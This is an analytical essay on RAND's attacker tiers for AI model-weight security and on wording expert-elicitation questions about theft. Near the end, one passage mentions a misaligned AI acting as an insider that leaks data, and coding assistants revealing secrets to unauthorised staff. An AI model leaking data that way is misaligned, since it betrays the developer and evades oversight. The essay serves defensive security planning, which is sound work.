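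Access is a bigger problem for the top two tiers. RAND states that the outsiders in OC1 to OC3 have no existing access to the developer, but it doesn't specify this for OC4. Because each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it, and OC3 includes insiders, an expert could assume that a spy agency starts with a senior researcher on its side. She could also assume that it has to recruit or plant one first. If she thinks the agency has a 75% chance with someone inside and a 30% chance without, her score is 4 or 2 depending on which she assumes.

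Finally, the tiers classify operations, but people tend to think in terms of attackers. A well-known criminal group's operations are OC3 when it makes a serious effort, OC2 when the target is a low priority, and OC1 when it attacks thousands of companies indiscriminately. A leading state's routine operations are OC4, and only its few most important ones are OC5. An expert who equates OC5 with "China" and OC4 with "a less capable country" will give OC4 scores that are too low for China's routine operations.

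### The average attacker or the best one

According to RAND's box of definitions, a score describes the attacker in the tier who is best at the attack, but according to the note under the table, it describes "a single arbitrary actor".

The difference matters most for OC3, which RAND acknowledges is the most diverse tier. RAND says it grouped insiders with outside criminals because robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, though only some of the measures are the same. That is a sensible reason to put them at the same security level, but they may still differ in how likely they are to succeed at a particular attack.

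Suppose insiders succeed at an attack 70% of the time and outsiders 20% of the time. On the box's definition, the tier's chance is 70%, a score of 4. If "arbitrary" means an attacker drawn at random, the answer depends on how many of the attackers are insiders:

| Share of OC3 attackers who are insiders | Chance for a random attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 or 2 |
| One in ten | 25% | 2 |
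| Half | 45% | 3 |
| Nine in ten | 65% | 4 |

RAND doesn't estimate this share, so experts who tried to follow the note would have had to guess it. "Arbitrary" can also mean any attacker one chooses, including the weakest. Under that reading, the answer would be 20% regardless of the share.

RAND gave the experts the box, so most of them probably rated the best attacker. That suits RAND's purpose, because a developer at SL3 has to stop the tier's most capable members as well as its average ones. However, a reader who sees only the table and its note could think the 70% is a typical attacker's chance of success. With ten such attackers, one of them an insider, that reader would expect seven successes instead of 2.5.

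The choice could also change which protections a developer needs. Fourteen of the 38 attack vectors first score above 1 at OC3, more than at any other tier, and ten of those score exactly 2. Suppose that for wiretapping, one of those ten, the best OC3 attackers have a 30% chance of success, the others have 5%, and one attacker in ten is as good as the best. The average is then 7.5%. Scoring the average would lower wiretapping from 2 to 1, and under RAND's rule, defences against it would move from SL3 to SL4.

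Rating the best attacker for each vector has a drawback too, because the best attacker changes from row to row. Consider a theft in two steps, where the thief must reach the machines that hold the weights and then defeat the software that protects them:

| Attacker | Reaching the machines | Defeating the software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Criminal gang | 20% | 70% | 14% |
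| Best attacker for each step | 90% | 70% | 63% |

The two steps would score 5 and 4, and multiplying the probabilities behind those scores would give 63%. But no single attacker in the table has more than a 14% chance. The 63% is the chance for a gang and an insider who are already working together. If the gang has a 70% chance of bribing the insider, their joint chance is 44%, so the combination isn't absurd, but the calculation has to include the bribe.

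For OC5, the most capable attacker may also depend on the developer's nationality. Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013) reported that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had the most advanced capabilities. For many attacks on an American company, the most capable state could be the United States itself. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker, which would rule this out, but the box doesn't repeat that assumption.

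### Where the experts disagreed

RAND doesn't publish individual experts' scores, but it describes where the experts differed. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied little on digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords, and a great deal on physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence, and unusual ways of reaching data, such as wiretaps. Opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks and on access to zero-days at scale, even though the latter is a digital attack.

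The experts mostly agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. An average score can't show this agreement, because a 3 could mean "about an even chance" or "no idea".

Part of the agreement about the lower tiers may come from the scale. An expert who puts an amateur's chance of success at 0.1% and one who puts it at 15% both give a score of 1, so they appear to agree. In the published table, 54% of the scores for OC1 to OC3 are either 1 or 5, the two ends of the scale, compared with 39% for OC4 and OC5. Disagreement about the top tiers was therefore more likely to show in the scores, though this probably doesn't explain the whole difference in agreement.

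In the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts' views on physical protection differed by professional background. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

There are at least three possible explanations for such a split. Imagine that a security engineer gives side-channel attacks by an OC4 attacker a 1, and a former intelligence officer gives them a 3:

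| Why they differ | The engineer | The officer | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different knowledge | Has never heard of a successful case | Knows of several that never became public | Sharing the cases, if the law allows it |
| Different beliefs | Thinks the known methods would fail against the developer's hardware | Has seen the same evidence and thinks they would work | A test on that hardware |
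| Different readings of the tier | Pictures hackers working remotely for a state | Pictures a team with equipment in the building next door | A fuller description of the attacker |

The explanation with the best direct support is that experts disagree because they know different things. RAND writes that even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools, or assume they are infeasible, especially tools that well-resourced states use. These gaps in knowledge would lead experts to disagree more about state attackers and about methods that academics seldom study, which is what RAND observed.

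But experts who pictured different attackers would produce much the same pattern. There aren't many ways to picture one amateur with $1,000. OC4 has 100 people from several professions, so an expert who has only worked with hackers may fill the team with hackers, while a former spy may add agents and burglars. The definition mentions human intelligence and physical operations, which should limit these differences, but an expert rating dozens of vectors may go by the tier's title instead. RAND warns that the titles are only intuitive examples and that the definitions take precedence.

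The 2026 study's guide for coding workshop and interview notes describes the tiers more briefly, which could lead to different readings. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe OC3 as "targeted attacks, persistent actors", which leaves out insiders. They describe OC4 as state-supported or advanced actors, and OC5 as nation-state attacks or those with a large commitment of resources. Someone using only this guide might file a remark about an ordinary intelligence agency under OC5, although the full definition puts most such agencies' operations in OC4. The guide was for sorting notes, not rating attacks, so it may not have affected the scores.

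Different beliefs are the hardest of the three to identify, because one must first check that the experts share the same evidence and picture the same attacker. The split over physical protection may also reflect different values. The participants were judging whether defences were worth having, and an engineer may agree that an attack is feasible but think that soundproofing costs too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report something similar about measures that reduce productivity. Those who stressed the need for security and those who stressed the lost productivity generally didn't dispute each other's point.

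The published data can't separate these explanations. Neither study gives scores by professional background or records which attacker each expert pictured. RAND's 2024 workshops let experts discuss their scores, which might have exposed different readings, but there are no published scores from before and after the discussions to compare. The 2026 study was also small. Of its 20 participants, it lists four under security engineering, three under human intelligence attacks and three under hardware security. In groups this small, one or two people with strong opinions can create an apparent difference between professions.

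### Classifying attackers by what they can do

Other schemes avoid some of these problems by sorting attackers differently. In 2013 the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a report by a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, set out six tiers based mainly on methods:

| Tier | Attackers |
|---|---|
| I | People who rely on malicious code that others have developed |
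| II | More experienced people who can build their own tools from publicly known flaws |
| III | People who find and use unknown malicious code, often to steal data and sell it to criminals |
| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams that discover new flaws and develop exploits |
| V | States that create flaws in products by interfering with their design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | States that combine hacking with all their military and intelligence capabilities, and can do so at scale |

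The board's example from the top of its scheme is a Soviet operation against American diplomats. Between 1976 and 1984, 16 modified IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. A hidden device in each one transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of the operation through a tip from a friendly intelligence service, and even then about 25 engineers needed X-rays to find the modification. The method is enough to place the operation in the board's scheme, but placing it among RAND's tiers would require a guess, because the board doesn't report how many people or how much money the operation required.

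A scheme based on methods leaves less room for arguments about salaries and team size. It also separates hackers who work remotely from a state that uses every means available, which could have helped the engineer and the officer. But it has no obvious place for an angry employee who acts alone, and it includes bribery and blackmail by spies only as one of Tier VI's techniques.

The Defense Science Board recognised two other difficulties that also apply to RAND's tiers. First, the most capable attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to avoid exposing their better ones. Second, the Pentagon's own test teams at the time "invariably" got into its networks with Tier I and II techniques. So an expert who says a Tier VI state could steal a file may mean only that it could send a convincing phishing email, which a much weaker attacker could also do.

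States may also use criminals as proxies and give them better tools. In RAND's terms, a gang of ten with exploits from an intelligence service has the headcount of OC3 and some of the infrastructure of OC4. Experts could reasonably put it in either tier.

### Which attackers a developer plans to stop

AI developers make their own choices about which attackers are in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, took effect on July 8, 2026. It recommends different protection against theft depending on what a model can do:

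- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, developers should guard against individuals and relatively small teams. The security measures it mentions are precautions against "opportunistic theft".
- If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, developers should also guard against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, which would probably require roughly RAND's SL4.
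- If a model could automate the work of large teams of top researchers, developers should guard against users backed by leading states and against malicious insiders, up to and including the company's own chief executive. Anthropic again expects this to require roughly SL4.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it can't commit to following them alone.

The last item shows why naming a type of attacker isn't enough. "Backed by top-tier states" could mean either the routine operations that SL4 should stop or the top-priority ones that call for SL5. An expert who assumes a top-priority operation will think SL4 is too weak.

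Anthropic's framework also makes the choice of attacker depend on politics. It would calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry. Members of the regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the most capable attacker joined, the security requirement could fall even if that attacker's abilities hadn't changed. An expert who didn't know it had joined would still include that attacker when judging feasibility.

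Insiders are the other group that developers explicitly include or exclude. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

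A minor revision of this kind can greatly change a feasibility score. In the example where insiders succeed 70% of the time and outsiders 20%, excluding every insider lowers the score for the best OC3 attacker from 4 to 1 or 2. Anthropic excluded only some insiders, so the effect would be smaller if the remaining ones were nearly as capable. Either way, an expert who rates Anthropic's standard against RAND's OC3 includes people the standard doesn't claim to stop. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, while the recommendation about malicious executives applies only once AI can automate research.

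### AI agents and tiers based on headcount

RAND defines its attacker tiers by people and months of work, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can now do some of that work. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to taking the data out. He said relatively unsophisticated criminals had also profited, for instance by making and selling AI-generated ransomware.

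Meserole gives examples instead of success rates, so his testimony doesn't show how much agents raise an attacker's chances. It does show that attackers at both ends of RAND's range are using agents. Amateurs may also be able to afford them. At RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of running a model, each attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack would cost less than $500, which is within the OC1 budget. The newest models may cost more, and an amateur may not have access to them.

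It is unclear how an expert should classify an attacker helped by AI agents. Ten people working for four months put in 40 person-months. If agents did 90% of this work, one person could do the rest in four months. Some experts would call this an OC2 operation, or OC1 if the person had little skill, because only one person is involved. Others would call it OC3, because the definition covers operations "comparable to" ten professionals and doesn't require ten people.

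RAND's wording favours classifying attackers by capability, but classifying them by the people involved is also workable. If experts classify by the people involved, the scores for amateurs will rise as agents improve. In RAND's 2024 table, finding and exploiting a zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 4 for OC3, so an amateur with a very good agent might raise the OC1 score from 1 to 4. If experts classify by capability, the scores stay the same and more people move into the higher tiers. Problems arise if some experts use one approach and some the other. A developer could also misread results from the capability approach, because SL1 would still be described as stopping "amateur attempts" even though many real amateurs had become OC3 attackers.

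The standard of comparison can also change. Ten experienced professionals in 2026 have agents too, so an expert who compares an amateur's operation with theirs needs to know whether to assume the professionals have 2024 or 2026 tools. The same expert could place the operation in OC3 by the 2024 standard and in OC2 by the 2026 standard.

Agents also help with some kinds of attack more than others. They can write code and search for flaws, but they can't carry a drive out of a building or spend a year working undercover as a technician. An amateur with a good agent might be comparable to OC3 in hacking but still OC1 at physical break-ins. RAND knew that it was combining several kinds of strength into a single scale, and that scale describes attackers less accurately when one kind grows much faster than the others.

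An AI agent can even be the insider. Anthropic plans to monitor its internal development for concerning behaviour by insiders, including "AI systems themselves". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access could reveal secrets to employees who aren't authorised to see them, and their coding guide has an entry for a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from its developer's) that leaks data. Such an attacker doesn't fit naturally into RAND's tiers, because it has extensive access and possibly great skill but no headcount or budget of its own.

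### Ways to fix the attacker, and what they cost

A questioner could name a reference attacker, such as a particular intelligence service or criminal group, and ask experts to rate an operation by that group. The experts would have a real record to draw on and wouldn't have to decide whether a budget includes salaries. But those who know the group best may have learned about it through classified work and be unable to explain their answers. Others may know it only from news reports, which tend to cover operations that went wrong. The answers also apply only to that group, and will go out of date if it acquires better tools or a new government gives it different orders.

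Another option is to describe the attacker as a profile, with separate entries for people, skill, money, time, tools, access and so on. This makes the assumptions visible, and a developer can choose the profile closest to the attacker it worries about. But six attributes with three levels each give 729 attackers, and rating them all on RAND's 38 vectors would take 27,702 judgments, compared with 190 for RAND's five tiers. Five carefully chosen profiles would also take only 190, though they would leave gaps between them, and a developer whose likely attacker fell into one would have to interpolate.

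The easiest change is to split OC3 into outsiders and insiders. This adds 38 judgments, for a total of 228, and removes the largest known mixture of attackers from the scores. RAND could still have one SL3, in keeping with its reason for combining the two groups, by requiring protection whenever either group scores above 1. Splitting the tier wouldn't help much with AI agents or settle whether an OC4 agency already has someone inside the company, though one added sentence could settle the latter.

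For a study that covers many companies, splitting OC3 and specifying access for the top two tiers seems the best choice, since it leaves the rest of RAND's framework intact. A single developer deciding whether to adopt an expensive measure has more reason to write a full profile, because it needs estimates for only a few attackers and vectors. With any of these remedies, the description should include the date and the AI tools the attacker has at that time, because experts will otherwise disagree about what one person can do in a week.

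## Writing a question that experts can answer

Even with a full description of the attacker, "Could a state feasibly steal the weights?" is ambiguous unless the questioner also specifies the target, what counts as success, when timing starts and stops, whether detection matters, and whether to assume that anyone attempts the theft. These definitions take about a page for one question, so including them for every question in a study the size of RAND's could take more time than most experts are willing to give.

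### Rewriting the official's question

Each step of the rewriting answers something that the clairvoyant, who knows every fact, would otherwise have to ask about the wording:

| Step | What the questioner adds | What the clairvoyant would otherwise ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A foreign intelligence service with a stated staff, budget and set of tools | Which state, and how hard does it try? |
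| Target | A named model at a developer with listed defences | Whose weights, and how well protected? |
| Success | A complete copy that works about as well as the original | Is half the file enough? Is an imitation? |
| Start and deadline | January 1 to December 31, 2027 | By when, and counting from what? |
| Detection | The copy counts whether or not anyone notices | Does a theft that the developer discovers still count? |
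| Attempt | The service begins one operation | What if nobody tries? |

The questioner then replaces "could feasibly" with "what is the probability", so that experts don't need a threshold of their own. The developer can apply RAND's 20% cut-off to the answers, or another that suits the cost of its defences. The final wording is:

> Suppose a foreign intelligence service begins one operation against Developer D on January 1, 2027, to copy the weights of Model M. What is the probability that it will have a complete, usable copy by the end of December 31, 2027, whether or not anyone notices?

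The experts receive these definitions with it:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Service | It assigns 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations. It can spend up to $10 million on top of salaries, and has the tools and infrastructure in attachment A, including AI tools. |
| Position at the start | The service has no access to the developer's systems, has nobody working for it inside the company, and knows of no particular weakness there. |
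| Methods | The service will use hacking, deception, bribery and secret entry if they help, but not armed force. |
| Defences | The developer has the defences in attachment B all year. It installs routine updates, and responds to anything it notices in the way that attachment B describes. |
| Complete usable copy | The service has the file, and the key if the file is encrypted, on machines that the developer doesn't control. The copy scores at least 95% as high as the original on the tests in attachment C. An imitation trained on the model's outputs doesn't count. |
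| One operation | This includes everything the service tries during the year. |

The phrase "knows of no particular weakness" keeps experts from imagining different attackers. Without it, some may assume that a service wouldn't attack unless it already knew a way in, while others may picture a service that attacks because its government ordered it to. An expert could give the first a 60% chance of success and the second 30%, so the questioner has to choose between them.

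The main question assumes an attempt, so a companion question covers willingness:

> What is the probability that, during 2027, at least one foreign intelligence service will begin an operation of this kind with 50 to 200 staff against Developer D to copy the weights of Model M?

Another covers cost at a stated probability:

> If everything else stays the same, what is the smallest budget on top of salaries that would give the service a 50% chance of success? Count only spending on this operation, not tools that the service already owns. Answer "none" if no budget would be enough.

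If an expert answers 30% to the main question and 20% to the question about willingness, her answers imply a 6% chance that such an operation takes place and succeeds, assuming at most one service tries. The true figure is higher if services tend to attack companies where they already know a weakness, because the main question rules out that advantage.

Her answer to the cost question also helps show whether she understood the main one. She gave the service a 30% chance with $10 million, so it must need more than $10 million for a 50% chance. If she answers $5 million, she has probably changed an assumption between the two questions, such as by counting access to the weights as success.

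### Two experts with the same beliefs

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about everything relevant, including what each kind of service could do against each set of defences. They also agree that there is a 20% chance that a service tries. When an official asks whether a state could feasibly steal the weights, Ana says yes and Ben says no, because they fill the gaps in the question differently. Here are the probabilities behind their answers as the questioner settles one point after another:

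| Point the questioner settles | Ana had assumed | Ben had assumed | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90% | 1% |
| Attacker | A leading state's top-priority operation | A small country's service | 75% | 2% |
| Target | The defences of 2026 | The defences planned for 2029 | 60% | 3% |
| Success | Access to the weights is enough | Only a complete copy counts | 40% | 3% |
| Start and deadline | Three years | One year | 30% | 3% |
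| Detection | It doesn't matter | Nobody may notice | 30% | 6% |
| Attempt | The service tries | The service may not try | 30% | 30% |

Ben's 1% is the product of a 20% chance that the service tries, a 10% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 50% chance that nobody notices. Once the questioner specifies the attacker and the defences, Ben's estimate of the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%. The other two factors no longer apply when the questioner asks him to assume that the service tries and to ignore whether anyone notices. Ana and Ben then both answer 30%. They also both put the chance that the service tries at 20%, and they agree on the budget needed for a 50% chance of success.

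A questioner who settled every point except the last would have reported expert estimates ranging from 6% to 30%. Readers might have thought the experts disagreed about how good intelligence services are.

Specifying one detail of a question can also make experts' answers diverge. Suppose Carla pictures a strong intelligence service attacking strong defences, Dev pictures a weak service attacking weak defences, and both put the chance of theft at 30%. If the question then specifies a strong service but not the defences, Carla still says 30%, but Dev, who still pictures weak defences, may say 80%. They had agreed only by coincidence, so their agreement is no reason to keep the original question.

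### Finding the ambiguity that remains

The person who writes a question already knows what it is supposed to mean, which makes its gaps hard to see. Several checks can help:

- Try the question on three or four people with similar backgrounds to the panel, and note everything they ask before answering.
- Have each expert restate the question in her own words. If she says "So you want to know whether they'd get in", she has missed the definition of success.
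- Record the assumptions behind each answer, such as the attacker she pictured and the way in that she thought most likely.
- When two experts disagree, ask each of them to answer using the other's assumptions. If Ben says 90% on Ana's assumptions, the two of them had been answering different questions.
- Revise the wording between rounds and have everyone answer again.

The last step matters because answers given before a definition changes apply to the old wording. In RAND's 2026 study, participants rated attacks on worksheets before a workshop that included sessions on refining the definitions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used ratings from both. They don't say how much the definitions changed or whether participants re-rated attacks they had already rated. Half of the participants weren't at the discussion.

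A small study by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, shows what such checks can uncover. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about a criminal gang that attacks a large company. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The question began "What is the probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware", and assumed the gang had help from a language model. For each of five hacking exercises, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve. They also learned that forecasters in another study had put the gang's chance of success without a model at 25%.

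Despite this detail, the experts asked what level of defence to assume, how long the gang had, and how good a typical gang was at using language models. The wording also didn't specify whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once, or whether it needed several tries. The experts made slightly different assumptions when answering. Murray and colleagues had to discard two people's answers after discussions following the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question.

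The experts' written reasons reveal two more problems that percentages alone would not have shown. In the study's model of an attack, creating and deploying the malware is one step, and spreading through the company's network is part of the next. One expert nevertheless gave the malware step a higher probability partly because the language model would help attackers with "spreading inside the network". The same expert wrote about "the attacker I'm modeling", which suggests that each participant had to invent one.

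### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's workshop used the IDEA procedure ("Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate"). Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, and each gives a second, private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. According to Murray and colleagues, the discussion is meant to resolve ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

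Victoria Hemming and colleagues wrote a step-by-step guide to the method, *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2017). It is aimed at conservation and natural resource management, but its abstract also mentions uses in biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting.

IDEA's interval questions ask for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce the errors people make when someone asks them for, say, a 90% range. But the organisers then have to convert the ranges to the same confidence before comparing them. A simple method is to stretch each side in proportion. If an expert is *c* percent confident, then for a 90% range

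new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lower limit) × 90/*c*,

and the upper limit moves up by the same rule. Suppose one expert's best guess is 30%, with a range of 15 to 50% and 60% confidence. Another gives the same best guess, with a range of 8 to 60% and 90% confidence. The first range looks much narrower, but stretching it gives 7.5 to 60%, almost the same as the other. The method is crude, and can produce limits below zero or above 100%, which the organisers have to cut off.

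The question also has to define the quantity that the expert's range is meant to contain. If it asks whether one service copies one file, the clairvoyant knows only whether that happens, so there is no "true" 30% for the range to contain. The questioner can instead ask the expert to imagine 1,000 developers that all match the description, each facing one such operation, and to estimate how many would lose their weights. Her range then reflects her uncertainty about things that affect all of these developers. For example, if she says "between 50 and 600", she may be unsure whether a new kind of secure chip works. With only a few developers, the range would also have to allow for luck.

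### Does clearer wording reduce disagreement?

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in a case study on natural resource management. It reports that the discussion and second round helped to remove linguistic ambiguity and improved the experts' judgements further. Combined judgements almost always did better than individual ones. This is encouraging, particularly because the results concern accuracy as well as agreement. But experts also share evidence during the discussion, so clearer language may not be the only reason for the improvement.

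SaferAI's published answers show how this works in a single group of people. Here are the lowest and highest estimates for the first four exercises, before and after discussion:

| Exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 75% | 25.5 to 30% |
| 2 | 25.1 to 55% | 27 to 45% |
| 3 | 30 to 50% | 30 to 45% |
| 4 | 32 to 60% | 33 to 60% |

Nearly all of the change for the first exercise comes from one expert, who went from 75% to 30%. The exercise was easy, and the other experts thought a model able to solve it would hardly help the gang. A misreading could plausibly explain the 75%, but the expert left no written reason and may instead have been persuaded to lower the estimate.

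The fourth exercise shows that agreement within a group can grow without the question becoming clearer. The participants discussed it in two separate groups. After discussion, the estimates within each group were closer together, at 55%, 60% and 60% in the first group and 33% from both experts in the second. But the gap between the groups' averages had grown from 18 percentage points (about 52% and 34%) to 25 points (58% and 33%).

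The groups settled on different arguments. The first group reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second group thought that the exercises were much tidier than real attacks, and that few people know how to use a language model well. The groups disagreed partly about whether the exercises predict success in real attacks. But they may also have pictured gangs with different skills, which a better description of the gangs could have prevented. If everyone had been in one group, the final answers might have looked like a consensus.

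Each exercise had only five to seven people, and nobody compared the question with a clearer version. A better test would give half of a large panel the vague question and the other half the precise one, with no discussion, and compare how much the answers vary within each half. It would also need questions with known answers, because experts could agree more and still be wrong.

### A larger study of AI and cyberattacks

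SaferAI followed its workshop with a more ambitious project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It modelled nine kinds of attack by actors from RAND's five tiers and estimated how much AI would increase the damage. None of them is the theft of model weights. The closest is espionage in which an OC5 attacker takes data out of the victim's network.

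The questions separate several quantities that the word "feasible" combines. For each kind of attack, the model's inputs are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The model divides success into steps, and experts estimate the chance of completing each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. With this instruction, RAND's scores could have been multiplied safely.

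The experts gave a single probability for each type of step, even if the attacker has to perform it several times. This kept the number of questions manageable, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it loses some accuracy. For example, an attacker who has found one way to move through a network may find the second move easier.

Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the attacks, in which an OC3 gang breaks into a small company, steals its data and locks its files for ransom. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons. They did this in two rounds, with an online discussion in between.

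Some of the results show how difficult this was:

- Estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied much more than estimates of probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit.
- One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently having ignored that value.
- Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability, although the others thought that more capable AI would help more.
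- Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know that others disagree. Others hardly did so. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

The first result suggests that the companion question on cost will produce a wider spread of answers than the main question, even if both are worded equally clearly. Estimates of 10% and 40% differ by a factor of four, and estimates of $5 million and $100 million differ by a factor of 20. A questioner who sees cost estimates that far apart should check the experts' assumptions before concluding that the wording failed.

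### The case against precise questions

Precise questions take up a lot of experts' time. Asking for the chance of success, willingness, cost and time for each of RAND's 190 pairings of vector and tier would take 760 questions. If each took the 15 minutes that SaferAI's workshop allowed per exercise, one expert would need 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. In SaferAI's larger study, 50 estimates per expert took weeks or months of work. The pool of experts is also small. At least two of the workshop's named participants later co-authored the larger study.

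Most of the 760 answers wouldn't change any decision. Murray and colleagues saved time by not asking about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Using RAND's rule for setting security levels would save more, because the rule depends only on the weakest tier of attacker for which a vector scores above 1. Higher tiers include the abilities of lower ones, so the only scores that matter for each vector are those for that tier and the one below it. Ten vectors score above 1 even for amateurs, so they need one careful estimate each. The other 28 need two. This makes 66 estimates instead of 190, provided that the existing scores show roughly where the weakest such tier lies for each vector.

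Another option is to have language models play the experts. Murray and colleagues tried this with five invented personalities. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in this way, cites another study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and tended to be too high. Because the errors go in both directions, a fixed correction wouldn't remove them. A model also can't supply a former intelligence officer's knowledge of cases that never became public, which is a major reason to ask such a person about state attackers.

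Exact numbers may also suggest knowledge that nobody has. A reader who sees "30%" in a report may assume that someone measured it. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which labels like "high" and "medium" don't show.

The objection is mistaken because a precise question can have an imprecise answer. An expert can reply to the final wording with "somewhere between 5 and 60%", and this can still be useful. If the theft would cause a loss of $200 million, a measure that prevents it is worth between $10 million and $120 million. Such a measure is therefore worth buying at $5 million but not at $150 million, whatever the true probability within that range. The developer needs a better estimate only if the price falls between those two values, $10 million and $120 million.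 A vague question would leave the expert just as uncertain, and the developer wouldn't know how uncertain she was.

The reply is weaker once other people quote the report, because they tend to repeat the average and drop the range. An average of 30% looks the same whether everyone said 30% or half said 5% and half said 55%. Publishing each expert's range anonymously makes such disagreement harder to overlook, but people summarising the report can still leave it out.

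The most serious objection is that a narrow scenario may miss the attack that happens. The final wording excludes armed force, intelligence services that already have someone inside the company, criminals, and states that already know of a weakness. RAND also assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts, and no list of scenarios can describe those. A developer could get a low estimate for every scenario it asks about and still lose its weights to an attack it didn't ask about.

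Vagueness isn't a good remedy, because nobody can tell which of these possibilities an expert included in her answer. A broad question can be precise too:

> What is the probability that, at the end of December 31, 2027, anyone Developer D has not authorised will have a complete, usable copy of Model M's weights, however they obtained it?

Suppose an expert answers 15% to the broad question. Her answers to the narrower questions implied a 6% chance of theft by the kind of operation they described, so she thinks there is a 9% chance that a theft will happen only in some other way. If her broad answer were below 6%, she would have contradicted herself. A large gap means she thinks the developer's scenario leaves out most of the danger, so the developer should ask her what else she had in mind. However, the developer can't tell from the broad answer which defence to buy, and the expert's allowance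 for methods that nobody has thought of is bound to be a guess.

### Three compromises

A study with limited time can ask full questions about a few pairings, sort every pairing into broad bands, or have experts rank the attacks:

| Design | What each expert provides | What it suits | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full questions for a few decisive pairings | Probabilities and costs, with ranges and reasons | One developer deciding on an expensive measure | Dangers outside the chosen pairings |
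| Broad bands with fixed definitions | One band for each pairing | Setting security levels for many companies | Differences within a band |
| Rankings | An order from most to least likely | Deciding which attacks to investigate first | Whether any attack is likely enough to matter |

Suppose a developer is considering a $40 million programme against bribery, and a theft would cost it $200 million. The programme is worth buying if it would prevent a theft that has more than a 20% chance of happening. The developer needs estimates only for the attackers it expects to use bribery, perhaps three of RAND's tiers. Four questions about each tier makes twelve. At 15 minutes per question, an expert could answer them in three hours and spend the rest of the day explaining her assumptions. This design is the only one of the three that can justify a large purchase, because the others don't give the developer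 a probability and a cost to compare.

Bands suit a study like RAND's, which covers too many attacks for full questions and whose readers have different defences and different losses. But the bands don't have to be equally wide. RAND's lowest band, up to 20%, contains about a third of the scores, while two of its five bands lie wholly above 50%. A more useful set might be:

- less than 1%;
- at least 1% but less than 5%;
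- at least 5% but less than 20%;
- at least 20% but less than 50%;
- 50% or more.

Experts would still make 190 judgments, but a company with a 5% cut-off could use the results as easily as one with a 20% cut-off. An answer of exactly 20% would also belong to only one band. The study would no longer distinguish an attack with a 55% chance of success from one with a 95% chance, but few developers would treat the two differently when deciding whether they need a defence at all. The study should publish how many experts chose each band rather than an average, since bands of unequal width have no meaningful average.

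Rankings are the easiest answers to give, because an expert can be confident that bribery is more likely to work than an armed break-in without having a percentage for either. They help a security team with a fixed number of staff decide what to examine first, but they can mislead a team that is deciding what to buy. Suppose the top-ranked attack has a 40% chance of causing a $200 million loss, and stopping it costs $90 million. The second-ranked attack has a 10% chance of causing the same loss, and stopping it costs $5 million. The first defence costs more than the $80 million it would save on average, while the second would save an average of $20 million for $5 million, so the developer should buy only the second defence.

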